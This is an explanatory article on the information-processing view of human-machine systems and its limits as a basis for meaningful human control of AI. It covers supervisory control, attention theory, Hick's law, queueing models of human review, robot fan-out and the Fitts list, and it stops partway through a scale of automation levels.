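# The information-processing view of human-machine systems and its limits as a basis for meaningful human control

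## What is the information-processing view of human-machine systems?

The information-processing view is an approach to designing machines and the work people do with them. Designers who take this view model the operator, the person who uses, supervises or can intervene in a machine, as a processor of inputs with limited capacity. They seek good performance by choosing what information the operator receives, how much, and when. The approach grew out of military research in the 1940s and spread from cockpits and gun sights to power stations and air traffic control. It now shapes much of the thinking about how people can keep control of artificial intelligence systems.

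*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes a typical operator, who sits at a console spanning about 120 degrees of the field of view horizontally and 60 degrees vertically. Dials and digital readouts give the state of an automated plant, and coloured lights and switch positions show whether its sub-systems are running normally. One or more screens show a flow chart of the process, on which the operator can call up further values with a keyboard or light pen. The operator's job is to make sure that no variable strays too far from its desired value. A large power station may have thousands of displays and controls. The operator can read only one of them accurately at a time, and something may go wrong on another in the meantime.

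Chiou and Lee define the view in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for NATO. On this view, the operator is an information processor with limited resources, and the main way to fix problems in how operators trust and use a machine is to work out when to present "the right information at the right time". The aim is to maintain situation awareness, which means that the operator perceives the relevant facts, understands them and can project what will happen next. Chiou and Lee's definition is fair, although they think the view is too narrow a basis for control.

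Suppose the operator at the console misses a falling coolant level. A designer who takes the information-processing view looks for two kinds of cause that Chiou and Lee list, rather than blaming carelessness as a manager might. One is working conditions that use up the operator's capacity (workload, complex tasks, interruptions). The other is the amount, quality or timing of the information the machine transmitted. Perhaps the reading was on a screen that nobody had opened, or the alarm sounded along with forty others. Much of the view's appeal is that engineers can build remedies for faults like these and experimenters can test them.

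### From cockpits to the human data processor

The wartime work began with accidents, before there was a theory of information to apply to them. In 1942 Frederic Bartlett, who directed psychological research for the Royal Air Force at Cambridge, attributed about 70% of all accidents to human error, as Waterson (2011) recounts in *World War II and other historical influences*. Simulator experiments showed that fatigue, the usual explanation, was partly to blame, but so were poorly designed controls and instruments. In the best-known simulator, the Cambridge cockpit, the psychologist Kenneth Craik used a Spitfire cockpit with its controls intact and recorded pilots' movements on simulated flights while the experimenter worked the instruments mechanically. The pilots' skill depended largely on how the displays and controls were laid out and how the pilots interpreted them.

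In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, an American army psychologist, illustrated the change of outlook by treating a "pilot error" as a fault in the cockpit. He was investigating why pilots of the B-17 and several other aircraft kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The two controls were side by side and nearly identical. Copilots never made the mistake on the C-47, where the controls were apart and worked differently. Engineers only had to fix a small rubber-tired wheel to the end of one control and a wedge to the other, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, and the accidents stopped. This account comes from *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, a history that Roscoe (1997) wrote largely from memory and letters, so the accidents may not have ended as cleanly as it suggests.

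Researchers at Tufts College began a study of army anti-aircraft artillery in 1942, and British psychologists worked on the aiming of bombs and rifles. A gunner following a moving aircraft does much the same job as a servomechanism, a device that repeatedly measures an error and acts to reduce it. Craik developed this comparison in two papers, published posthumously in 1947 and 1948 under the joint title "Theory of the human operator in control systems". The first dealt with the operator as an engineering system and the second with man as an element in a control system. In Craik's account, the sense organs register the misalignment between sight and target, a computing system in the brain works out a correction, and the muscles amplify it. This allowed engineers to draw the person and the gun in one diagram and analyse them together.

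Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948, gave psychologists a way to measure what passes along such a chain. Shannon measured information by the uncertainty that a message removes, and he showed that every channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Psychologists soon began measuring people's capacity in the same terms. George Miller reviewed such experiments in 1956 and found that people can reliably tell apart only about seven values of a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone. Donald Broadbent built a wider theory of attention on the idea in his 1958 book *Perception and Communication*. He described a person as a channel of limited capacity, with a filter that lets through only part of what reaches the senses. His interest was also practical. As a wartime pilot he had flown an aircraft with two identical levers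 under the seat, and Waterson quotes his view that the technology was fine but "badly matched to human beings".

Moray considers the operator, for practical purposes, a "single channel information processor with limited capacity", but admits that psychologists do not use these words, borrowed from Shannon, quite as he did. To psychologists, "single channel" means that a person handles one input or output at a time, whatever its information content. "Limited capacity" means that even a single source can supply information faster than the person attending to it can process it.

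In *The human data processor as a system component*, Rasmussen (1974) applied the idea to industrial control rooms. Computers had given designers many new ways to format and encode plant data, and the designers needed to know which of them suited the way operators think. Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø research centre, acknowledged that he was simplifying, and wrote that man is "far more than a mechanistic data processor". But a designer has to plan the work of the person and the instruments as one integrated system, and to do that must treat the person as a versatile, predictable component.

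His model gives that component two processors. The conscious processor is slow, has little capacity and works step by step. It handles unfamiliar situations that call for reasoning or improvisation. The subconscious processor has a high capacity and works in parallel, recognising patterns, coordinating movement and maintaining a model of the surroundings. Rasmussen included both because laboratory tests had found people's capacity to be low, yet people recognise faces at a glance and drive through heavy traffic without noticing what their hands do. He prefaced the report with a passage from the French writer Xavier de Maistre, who held that man consists of a soul and a beast. De Maistre described burning his fingers on the fire tongs because the beast, which was making toast, reached for them while the soul's attention was elsewhere. If Rasmussen is right, a single figure for "the operator's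 capacity" means little unless one specifies which processor is at work. This complicates the information-processing view but doesn't overturn it, since both parts still process information.

### Supervisory control

Unlike the gunner, who acts all the time, the operator at Moray's console mostly watches, because the machine makes the corrections. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a machine does the work while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes.

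Some of the early work concerned remotely operated manipulators. To avoid dropping an object, a mechanical hand may have to react faster than a distant human can, so it needs some control of its own. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed such arrangements for the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles. By then, control was also being shared between people and machines in aircraft and process plants.

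*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts, gives the fullest early account of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the operator sets a computer's starting conditions, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer itself senses and acts on the process. The broader sense also includes a computer that only condenses data for display or turns a general command into detailed actions. The supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of computer is in use, because they have access to the process only through the computer. The name comes from an analogy with a manager who gives general directives to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

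Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps, which the plant operator can illustrate:

1. Plan: decide what the plant should produce today and which steps to leave to the computer.
2. Instruct: enter the set points, the values that the computer is to hold.
3. Monitor: watch the computer carry out the instructions and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic control when something fails or a task has to stop.
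5. Learn: use the experience to plan better next time.

The steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop with little delay. After an intervention, the operator takes longer to return to giving new instructions, and what the operator learns may not affect the plans for a long time.

Monitoring takes up most of the cycle because the computer does most of the other work. Moray points out that under normal conditions the system performs the control operations itself, so the operator's central task is to monitor it and detect failures. He defines a failure as a lasting change that will keep the plant's outputs out of range for long enough to need help from outside the automatic system. Until a failure occurs, the operator essentially searches through instruments that almost all read as they should. Once one occurs, the operator must resume active control, perhaps within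 seconds. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in a nuclear plant, electronics trigger the first response to an extreme abnormality, such as inserting the boron rods. The human supervisor handles the follow-up and all of the response to less threatening failures.

Supervisory control leaves the operator mainly with watchkeeping, a job that suits people badly. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had studied the vigilance of naval watchkeepers in the 1940s, and Roscoe calls it a common observation that people are "poor watchkeepers". This makes the design of the information especially important. Sheridan and Hennessy reason that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and could not weigh all of it even with full access. So the ideal system would provide all the information appropriate to the decision at hand and no more. It would present that information in the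 most understandable form, draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least lay out their likely results. This specification follows the information-processing view, but a machine that suggests what to do goes beyond informing the operator and begins to share in the decision.

There was little evidence for the specification at the time. Moray says that there was very little direct research on supervisory control and that he extrapolated most of what he offers from other studies. He quotes Rasmussen on how much laboratory work differs from plant operation. A laboratory subject is usually a novice with a clear goal and little at stake, whereas a plant operator is highly trained, has to infer the detailed goals, chooses the strategy and may face enormous costs.

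Moray also passes on the remark that some operators prefer older, less automatic plants with poorer displays, a preference that fits the specification badly. They say they felt they controlled the process itself on the old equipment, but on the new equipment they feel they control only the positions of indicators on the instruments. This evidence is anecdotal, and the operators may simply have liked what they knew. But they distinguish how well informed a person is from how much control that person has, which designers had tended to treat together.

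### Meaningful human control

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, made control a political question. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such weapons might lack. The subject has been on the agenda of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and a group of governmental experts has met regularly to discuss it since 2017. The delegates broadly agree that a person should keep a meaningful or appropriate level of control over a lethal system. However, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Boardman and McNeish found no agreed definition of such control and many competing terms for it, including "appropriate human judgment" and "sufficient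 human involvement".

The word "meaningful" rules out what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal human control", in which a person is in the system mainly to satisfy a policy and has little or no power over what it does. That person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine that nobody in that position could have controlled. Often the problem is that the person has too little time to act. In *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues give the examples of a driver whose partly autonomous car hands back control too late for the driver to react, and a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike.

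Boardman and Butcher had earlier defined human control as "the ability to make timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems" so as to reach the best possible operational outcomes. Their two aims were to meet ethical and legal obligations and to make the system work well.

The definition closely resembles the formula about the right information at the right time, with "informed" corresponding to the right information and "timely" to the right time. If control consists in informed and timely choice, then people who have spent decades designing displays and alarms for supervisors know how to build it. That makes the information-processing view a natural basis for meaningful human control, and a welcome one for engineers who must design a console to meet a requirement written by diplomats. According to a review that Boardman and McNeish cite, supervisory control is already the prominent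 model for controlling AI in use.

The definition also requires that the operator have a choice and that the choice influence the system, but the formula includes neither requirement. The reference to the best outcomes is odd, since a person can be fully in control and choose badly. A later NATO research group dropped it and referred instead to making informed choices in sufficient time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one.

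### Two claims about timely information

Anyone who bases meaningful human control on the information-processing view relies on two easily confused claims: that operators need timely information to have control, and that timely information is enough to give them control.

Hardly anyone disputes that operators need information. Even Chiou and Lee, despite their criticism, write that there is little to debate about the need to process and communicate it. The difficult cases concern who needs it and when. Boardman and McNeish note that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible, because an enemy has cut communications or because a defensive weapon must respond faster than a person can. People can then exercise control only in advance, by limiting where, when and how the system may act. They need information to set sensible limits before the system runs, since a display cannot help them at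 the moment of action.

The claim that timely information is enough is much stronger. The operator at the console may see on a clear display that the coolant is falling, with ten minutes to spare, but lack the authority to shut the plant down or find that the manual override does not work. Or the operator may have watched the automatic system recover so many times that waiting seems sensible. In the first two cases, the operator has the information but cannot act on it. The third is harder to classify, because a defender of the view can reply that this operator had not grasped how the automatic system would behave this time, and so did not really have the right information.

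That reply may be correct, but if "the right information" means whatever would have led the operator to act well, no accident could count against the claim, because every bad outcome would prove that some information was missing. Testing the claim requires deciding beforehand what an operator should know and by when, and then checking whether operators who know it in time actually direct the machine.

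## What does the view assume about operators, and how does it measure their limits?

A designer who must decide in advance what an operator should know, and by when, needs an account of how people turn information into action and how long that takes. Psychologists supplied one, and it rests on assumptions that designers rarely state. In *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, Palmer and Kimchi list five that they believed almost all information-processing psychologists held. They start from an analogy between the mind and a running computer program, which takes in data, transforms it and produces a result. Palmer and Kimchi were describing how psychologists build theories, but each assumption also has a use in design.

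### Five assumptions about the mind

Informational description is the assumption that any mental event, conscious or not, consists of an input, an operation on that input and an output. The description leaves out the signal's physical form. Palmer and Kimchi's example is Paul Revere, who arranged to learn the route of the British troops from lanterns in a church window, one for land and two for sea. Coloured lamps or cannon shots would have carried the same information if both parties had agreed on the code. Under this assumption, a designer can replace a dial with a spoken warning.

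A complex event also breaks down into simpler events, which break down further in turn. Palmer and Kimchi call this recursive decomposition. Searching a remembered list, for instance, consists of fetching an item, comparing it with the target, deciding whether the two are similar enough, and stopping or going on. A designer can break down "respond to falling coolant" in the same way, find the step at which operators fail, and redesign that step or give it to a machine. Palmer and Kimchi point out that none of the small steps is a search, because the search exists only in how the steps are arranged. A machine could therefore perform one step perfectly and still change the whole job.

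Flow continuity means that everything an operation needs must come from the operations that feed into it. Theorists often describe operations too loosely for anyone to check this, and Palmer and Kimchi recommend computer simulation partly because a program with a missing input won't run. The assumption gives designers a reason to check where each operation gets its inputs. If the decision to stop a pump depends on the trend in pressure, then a display, a colleague or the operator's memory has to supply that trend. If nothing does, the design is faulty even before anyone uses it.

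Flow dynamics is the assumption that an operation produces no output until it has received its input and had time to process it. Designers can therefore estimate how long each step takes, add up the estimates and compare the total with the time available. Adding them up also assumes that each stage finishes before the next begins. Saul Sternberg's experiments on memory in the 1960s made the idea of such discrete stages popular. In 1979 James McClelland proposed "cascade" processing instead, in which each operation passes on partial results almost at once, and these become more certain as processing continues. If he was right, an experienced operator may be reaching for the valve before they have finished reading the gauge, and adding up the stages overestimates the time needed. Palmer and Kimchi thought the matter was unsettled.

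The last assumption, physical embodiment, is that states of a physical system carry information and changes in those states perform the operations. A state that carries information is a representation, which stands for something else and preserves its structure. On a road map, for example, distances between circles match distances between towns. The assumption of physical embodiment lets a designer count glare, noise and tiredness as limits on processing, and move a representation from the operator's head to a screen. The flow chart at the operator's console is such a representation, and an operator who has it need not remember which pipe leads where.

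Shannon's unit of information, the bit, is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Palmer and Kimchi object that bits measure only the amount of information, or how surprising a message is, whereas psychologists mostly mean its content. They admit with some embarrassment that they have no agreed definition of information in that sense. If a corridor lamp and a coolant pump in a control room's charge fail equally rarely, their warning lights carry the same number of bits, even though the pump failure matters more. Moray likewise notes that events with equal information in the statistical sense can differ in importance. A designer can therefore use bits to estimate whether a channel is overloaded, but not to decide which message should go through it.

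### What designers have to add

To design a display from these assumptions, designers must also assume that they know the task in advance, that they can specify the relevant information, and that the operator's goals stay fixed. Psychology laboratory experiments are designed so that all three assumptions hold. Moray remarks that experimenters reject a subject who invents a different way of doing the task, even a more efficient one. None of the three is guaranteed in a control room, as Rasmussen's comparison with the laboratory implies.

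A sound experiment can give misleading results if it tests the wrong task. Bainbridge and Dorneich, in *Processes Underlying Human Performance*, describe an old altimeter in which three pointers moved over a single scale, each with a different multiplier. In tests of reading speed and accuracy, it was among the worst designs, and a plain digital readout was the best. The experimenters had assumed that the pilot's task was to read the altitude, but pilots have to control it. Altitude can change too fast in flight for a pilot to read the digits, and a pilot also needs to see how quickly it is changing, which a moving pointer shows well. Manufacturers eventually combined a pointer for the small, fast-changing numbers with digits for the large, slow ones.

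Bainbridge and Dorneich conclude that the classic approach, which divides behaviour into independent units of information, decision and action, is a powerful aid to interface design but an inadequate basis for supporting complex tasks. Pilots and air traffic controllers add their own knowledge to what the display shows them. Defenders of the approach can rightly point to the altimeter, which improved once designers described the task properly. But the design changed only after two decades and a repeat of the tests, and by then investigators had attributed many hundreds of deaths to misread altimeters.

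### From the senses to the response

Christopher Wickens, an American engineering psychologist, drew what is probably the best-known diagram of the operator as a series of stages. The console operator's response to the falling coolant goes through these stages as follows.

Sensing comes first, when light from the gauge reaches the eye and a sensory store briefly holds the image. The eye resolves detail only in the direction it is pointing, so the operator may not even sense a gauge at the far end of the console. Perception then uses long-term memory to give the image the meaning "coolant low". What people sense and what they perceive can differ a great deal. Strayer and Drews (2007), in *Attention*, describe an experiment in which viewers counted the passes made by the players in white in a basketball video. A person in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the game and beat their chest,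 and 58% of the viewers did not notice.

Next the operator holds the reading in working memory, which stores little and only briefly, compares it with the reading from a minute ago and works out what the fall might mean. Interruptions disrupt this stage. Bainbridge and Dorneich cite studies suggesting that finding an item on an unfamiliar screen layout can take 25 seconds or more, during which the operator is not thinking about the coolant. The operator then decides to open the backup valve rather than wait, and responds by turning the control.

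The gauge then either recovers or keeps falling, and this feedback closes the loop. Moray reports growing evidence that people controlling complex systems make slips quite often but are adept at noticing and correcting them before they affect the plant. If so, an operator who cannot see the results of an action loses one of the main protections against error.

Wickens's diagram shows attention as a supply that perception, working memory, decision and response share, so whatever one of them uses is unavailable to the rest. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 were absorbed in a landing gear problem on the approach to Miami. Someone had accidentally disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft was sinking at 200 feet a minute. All the information the crew needed was in the cockpit, but the pilots believed that the autopilot was still flying. They did not respond to a warning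 until too late, and about 100 people died.

The stages are less separate than they appear in the diagram. People can distinguish many colours side by side, but only about 11 hues when they see one at a time, because they must then compare it with colours they remember. Naming a colour therefore depends on memory as well as perception. Wickens partly accounted for this by linking long-term memory to perception. Even so, the diagram is more useful for helping a designer consider where a failure might lie than for timing a skilled operator's mental processes.

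### One channel or several pools

Later researchers revised Broadbent's theory that a filter blocks unattended messages based on their physical properties. Moray found in 1959 that people often notice their own name in a message they are ignoring, which they could not do if the filter blocked it completely. Anne Treisman proposed that the filter only weakens unattended messages. Others proposed that selection happens later, after people have worked out what every message means. Strayer and Drews credit a 1978 experiment by Johnston and Heinz with largely settling the dispute by showing that selection happens earlier or later depending on the demands of the task.

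By then many psychologists had stopped thinking of attention as a channel and begun thinking of it as a budget. In Daniel Kahneman's version people have one pool of attention, and spending more on one task leaves less for another. Wickens divided the pool. In his multiple resource theory, tasks differ in four ways:

- whether the input is seen or heard
- whether the material is verbal or spatial
- whether the work lies in perceiving and thinking or in responding
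- whether the response is spoken or manual

Two tasks interfere with each other more when they are closer together on these dimensions. An operator tracing a fault across a flow chart should therefore cope better with a spoken report than with a written one.

Researchers test such claims by giving people two tasks at once and measuring how much performance on each declines. In many of these experiments, performance on one task improves as performance on the other declines, as we would expect if both tasks drew on a single pool of mental resources. But a single pool can't easily explain cases of "perfect time-sharing", in which people do both tasks as well together as they do separately.

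Harold Pashler and others have used a more exact method. They present two signals in quick succession, each needing its own response. People respond slowly to the second signal when the gap is short and faster as it widens, until their reaction time levels off. Over the short gaps, shortening the gap by a millisecond often adds about a millisecond to the second reaction time. This is what one would expect if people could not choose the second response until they had chosen the first. Pashler concludes that people make central decisions one at a time, even if they can see, hear and move in parallel. Psychologists still disagree about whether this bottleneck is built into the mind or is a strategy people adopt.

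Phone use while driving is a practical test of multiple resource theory. Conversation is heard, verbal and spoken, whereas driving is mostly visual, spatial and manual, so the two tasks overlap about as little as everyday tasks can. Strayer and Drews nevertheless report that driving gets worse when drivers talk on the phone. The theory can accommodate this because both tasks involve thinking, but only if the theorist gives that shared demand a lot of weight. David Navon criticized this flexibility when he called resources a theoretical "soup stone". He suggested that tasks interfere because processing one disrupts the other, like cross-talk on a telephone line.

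The theories agree that a spoken alarm can reach an operator whose eyes are busy, but the same operator must still decide how to respond. Practice can help, because tasks that people rehearse in a consistent form become fast and automatic and stop drawing on limited attention. However, rare emergencies give operators little chance to practise.

### How long a choice takes

People respond more slowly when more things might happen. The Hick-Hyman law says by how much. If any of N signals is equally likely, and each calls for its own response, then the average reaction time is

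RT = a + b log₂ N

Here a is the time that does not depend on the number of alternatives, such as the time to move a finger, and b is the extra time for each bit of uncertainty. Two alternatives make one bit, four make two and eight make three. In William Hick's experiments, b was about 200 milliseconds, so doubling the number of alternatives added that much time. Hick interpreted this to mean that a person gains information at a constant rate, about five bits a second in these experiments.

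*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) describes the evidence for the law, which is narrower than its fame suggests. Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and gave the subject a Morse key for each finger. Every five seconds one lamp lit up, and the subject pressed the matching key. Hick was the only subject of the first experiment, and he had already done more than 8,000 practice trials. He found that log(N + 1) fitted the reaction times better than log N, where N is the number of alternatives, and explained the extra 1 by the subject's uncertainty about whether any lamp would light.

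In 1953, Ray Hyman added evidence that uncertainty, rather than the number of lamps itself, slows people down. He kept the number the same and made some signals more frequent than others, or made one signal predict the next. Reaction time still rose linearly with uncertainty, which for unequal probabilities is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the signals. Two equally likely signals give one bit. If one of them comes up nine times in ten, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, and people respond faster on average even though they still have two keys to choose from.

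When stimuli map naturally onto responses, reaction time barely rises with the number of alternatives. The number made virtually no difference when subjects rested their fingers on vibrators and pressed whichever one buzzed, or when they read numerals aloud. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*, describe eye movements as another exception, because the time people take to begin one does not depend on how many targets are possible.

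Practice has a similar effect. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, two months of practice cut the slope from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. After six months, another subject chose among ten keys about as fast as between two. In a third experiment, after more than 75,000 trials, responding to one of 1,023 possible signals took hardly longer than responding to one of 31. But the benefit holds only while the mapping stays the same. Bainbridge and Dorneich compare the order of three engine controls in wartime aircraft. A pilot who had learned in a B-25 to reach for them without looking would get two of the three wrong in a C-47 and all three wrong in a C-82.

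So b describes a person with a certain amount of practice at a certain mapping, not the capacity of operators in general. This fits Rasmussen's division between conscious and subconscious processing, but it makes it harder for psychology to supply a fixed number of bits per second for the engineering diagram.

Liu and colleagues argue that the law favors offering people more choices at a time, although designers often cite it as a reason to offer fewer. The arithmetic supports them. One choice among 16 commands takes a + 4b, while two successive choices among four take 2(a + 2b), which is longer by a. They add that the law rarely applies to real interfaces, since users spend most of their time searching and reading.

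### Work as a queue

Reaction times are fractions of a second, so they rarely cause an operator with minutes to spare to fail. A backlog of work is a more serious danger. If the operator can make only one central decision at a time, the others have to wait, and engineers can use queueing theory to model the operator as a single clerk serving a line of customers.

Suppose a reviewer checks cases that an AI system refers to a person and needs 90 seconds for each on average. Working without a break, the reviewer can clear 40 an hour, but delays grow sharply as arrivals approach that rate. In the simplest queue, cases arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average, and the reviewer takes the cases in order. If the reviewer can clear μ cases an hour and λ arrive, a case takes 1/(μ − λ) hours on average from arrival to decision. That is 6 minutes at 30 arrivals an hour and 30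 minutes at 38.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time from arrival to decision | Cases that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 35 | 88% | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 38 | 95% | 30 minutes | 72% |

If a decision is useless after ten minutes, this reviewer decides almost one case in five too late, despite being idle for a quarter of the time. At 38 cases an hour, most decisions come too late, although the reviewer is still below capacity and spends the same 90 seconds on each case. These are long-run averages, and a short shift that starts with an empty queue will go better. Above 40 cases an hour, the queue keeps growing, so it has no long-run average.

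Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for human review of AI output, which shows where the delay comes from. The average wait before a review begins is

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, s is the average time per case, and c² measures how much the cases vary (the variance divided by the square of the average). In the simple queue c² is 1. At 38 arrivals an hour the wait is therefore 19 × 1 × 1.5 = 28.5 minutes, and the review itself brings the total to 30.

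Variation matters because one long case delays every case behind it. If every case took exactly 90 seconds, the wait at 30 arrivals an hour would be 2.25 minutes. If a check instead takes only 60 seconds, but one case in 20 contains an error that the check misses and that later takes the reviewer another ten minutes, the average is still 90 seconds per case, yet the wait rises to about 7 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI assistance tends to produce this pattern, with quick drafts and occasional long repairs. A firm that measures only the average time per task will miss this pattern.

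Many designs ignore operators' limits. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) criticises research on human-AI collaboration for treating human effort as unlimited or as something a firm buys by the task, when most firms have a fixed team of experts and the real drawback of using them heavily is delay. One remedy is to refer fewer cases to them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that refers a case to a person when it cannot narrow its prediction to a single answer. When the reviewers near their limit, the system raises its permitted error rate so that it refers fewer cases. This keeps the queue short, but at busy times the system decides more cases alone and allows more mistakes.

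Reviewers may make a similar adjustment themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo derive from their mathematical model that a rational reviewer under pressure lets more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread, and spends less time on the ones they read, because each minute of checking delays every other case. Real reviewers may behave better or worse than this ideal. There is some evidence that high workloads reduce performance well before saturation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. For the reviewer, that would be 28 cases an hour.

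The order of service is harder to choose when the cases come from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. While an agent waits for an answer, it can work on other parts of its task, or find the answer itself and withdraw the question. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always best in this setting, because the right question to answer first depends on everything else that is waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which is optimistic for someone with a long queue.

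### How many robots one person can run

Roboticists ask the capacity question the other way round, taking the person as given and counting the machines. They call the answer fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed along with neglect time, the time a robot can work acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. In the form that Cummings and Mitchell give,

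fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10, because the operator can attend to nine other robots before the first one needs help again.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found that neglect time was hard to measure. They first left simulated robots to run until they got stuck, but the resulting figures were much too high because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get out of it. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and divided that by interaction time. Activity time can be long even when neglect time is short. A car, for example, is active the whole time someone is steering it, but the driver can hardly neglect it at all, so one person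 cannot drive two cars at once.

Interaction time varies with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer as the number of robots grows, and so does recalling if the robots' situations differ. An estimate based on one robot is therefore too optimistic for ten.

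Cummings and Mitchell added the time that robots spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the example waits two minutes on average before the operator gets to it, its fan-out drops from 10 to 4. Some of the waiting is queueing, which happens when two robots need help at once. The rest occurs because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not know that a robot is in trouble. This delay may last from seconds to minutes.

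Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting times mattered in a simulation where one operator supervised four highly autonomous drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew planned routes, while the operator replanned when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting times cut the number of drones one operator was predicted to handle by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness accounted for most of the waiting. Even when the automation handled everything except the exceptions, which should have removed most queues, unnoticed problems still cut the prediction by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell say their formula gives only an upper limit.

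More autonomy raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time, which makes it attractive to anyone short of operators. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that it can also leave a person less time to step in, just when that person has more systems to watch. Fan-out does not measure this loss, because it counts how many machines keep performing acceptably, regardless of who is directing them. If robots never needed instructions, fan-out would be infinite, but the operator would control nothing they did.

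## What happens to operators when machines take over part of the processing?

If a person can make only one central decision at a time while other work queues, the obvious remedy is to give some of the work to a machine. The designer then has to choose which tasks to hand over. Most discussions of that choice start from a list that the American psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951.

### The Fitts list

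Fitts edited an 84-page report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. His nine co-authors included Chapanis, who had sorted out the controls of the B-17. In 11 statements, they compared people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, give the original, which comes to this:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
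|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
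| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to the operator. But Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might do, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter when deciding what to automate. They were right to be cautious. By 2011 de Winter and Dodou could point to computers that rivalled people at recognising faces, reading lips and some kinds of inductive reasoning, and machines have since taken over more of the tasks the list gave to people.

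Critics have faulted the list for decades for leaving out fatigue, motivation and the organisation around the operator, assuming a fixed division of work, and offering no help with tasks that neither people nor machines do well. Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that it was still the most widely used technique of its kind. De Winter and Dodou explain its persistence by judging it as a scientific theory. It is simple, applies to both physical and mental work, and gives a definite answer, whereas many of its more elaborate successors work only in narrow fields or list considerations without leading to a decision. It also matches what engineers mostly do, which is automate routine work and keep diagnosis and planning for people. But this defence treats the list as an explanation of choices that engineers have already made, so it offers little to a designer who wants to know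 whether those choices were good.

Fitts's list also contains a paradox, which the psychologist James Reason described. A machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and only a flexible human can do the rest. The better psychologists understand the operator as a processor of information, the closer they come to specifying a machine that could replace the operator. Fitts had seen this by 1962, when he called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

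The rest of the 1951 report, which is much less read than the list, covers how automation affects operators. In it, Fitts and his colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. A controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without understanding the current traffic and how it developed shortly before. A pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. Fitts and his colleagues therefore wanted operators to have active tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives machines everything they do better.

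### Four stages, each with its own level

The Fitts list assigns whole functions to either people or machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divided each function into four stages that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These roughly follow the stages in Wickens's diagram of the operator. The machine may do none, some or all of the work at each stage, and the level of automation can differ between stages. One hospital system might diagnose a patient automatically and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another might choose the treatment after the doctor has made the diagnosis.

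The best-known scale of levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles. In its later form it has ten steps, which fit the decision stage best:

1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
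7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
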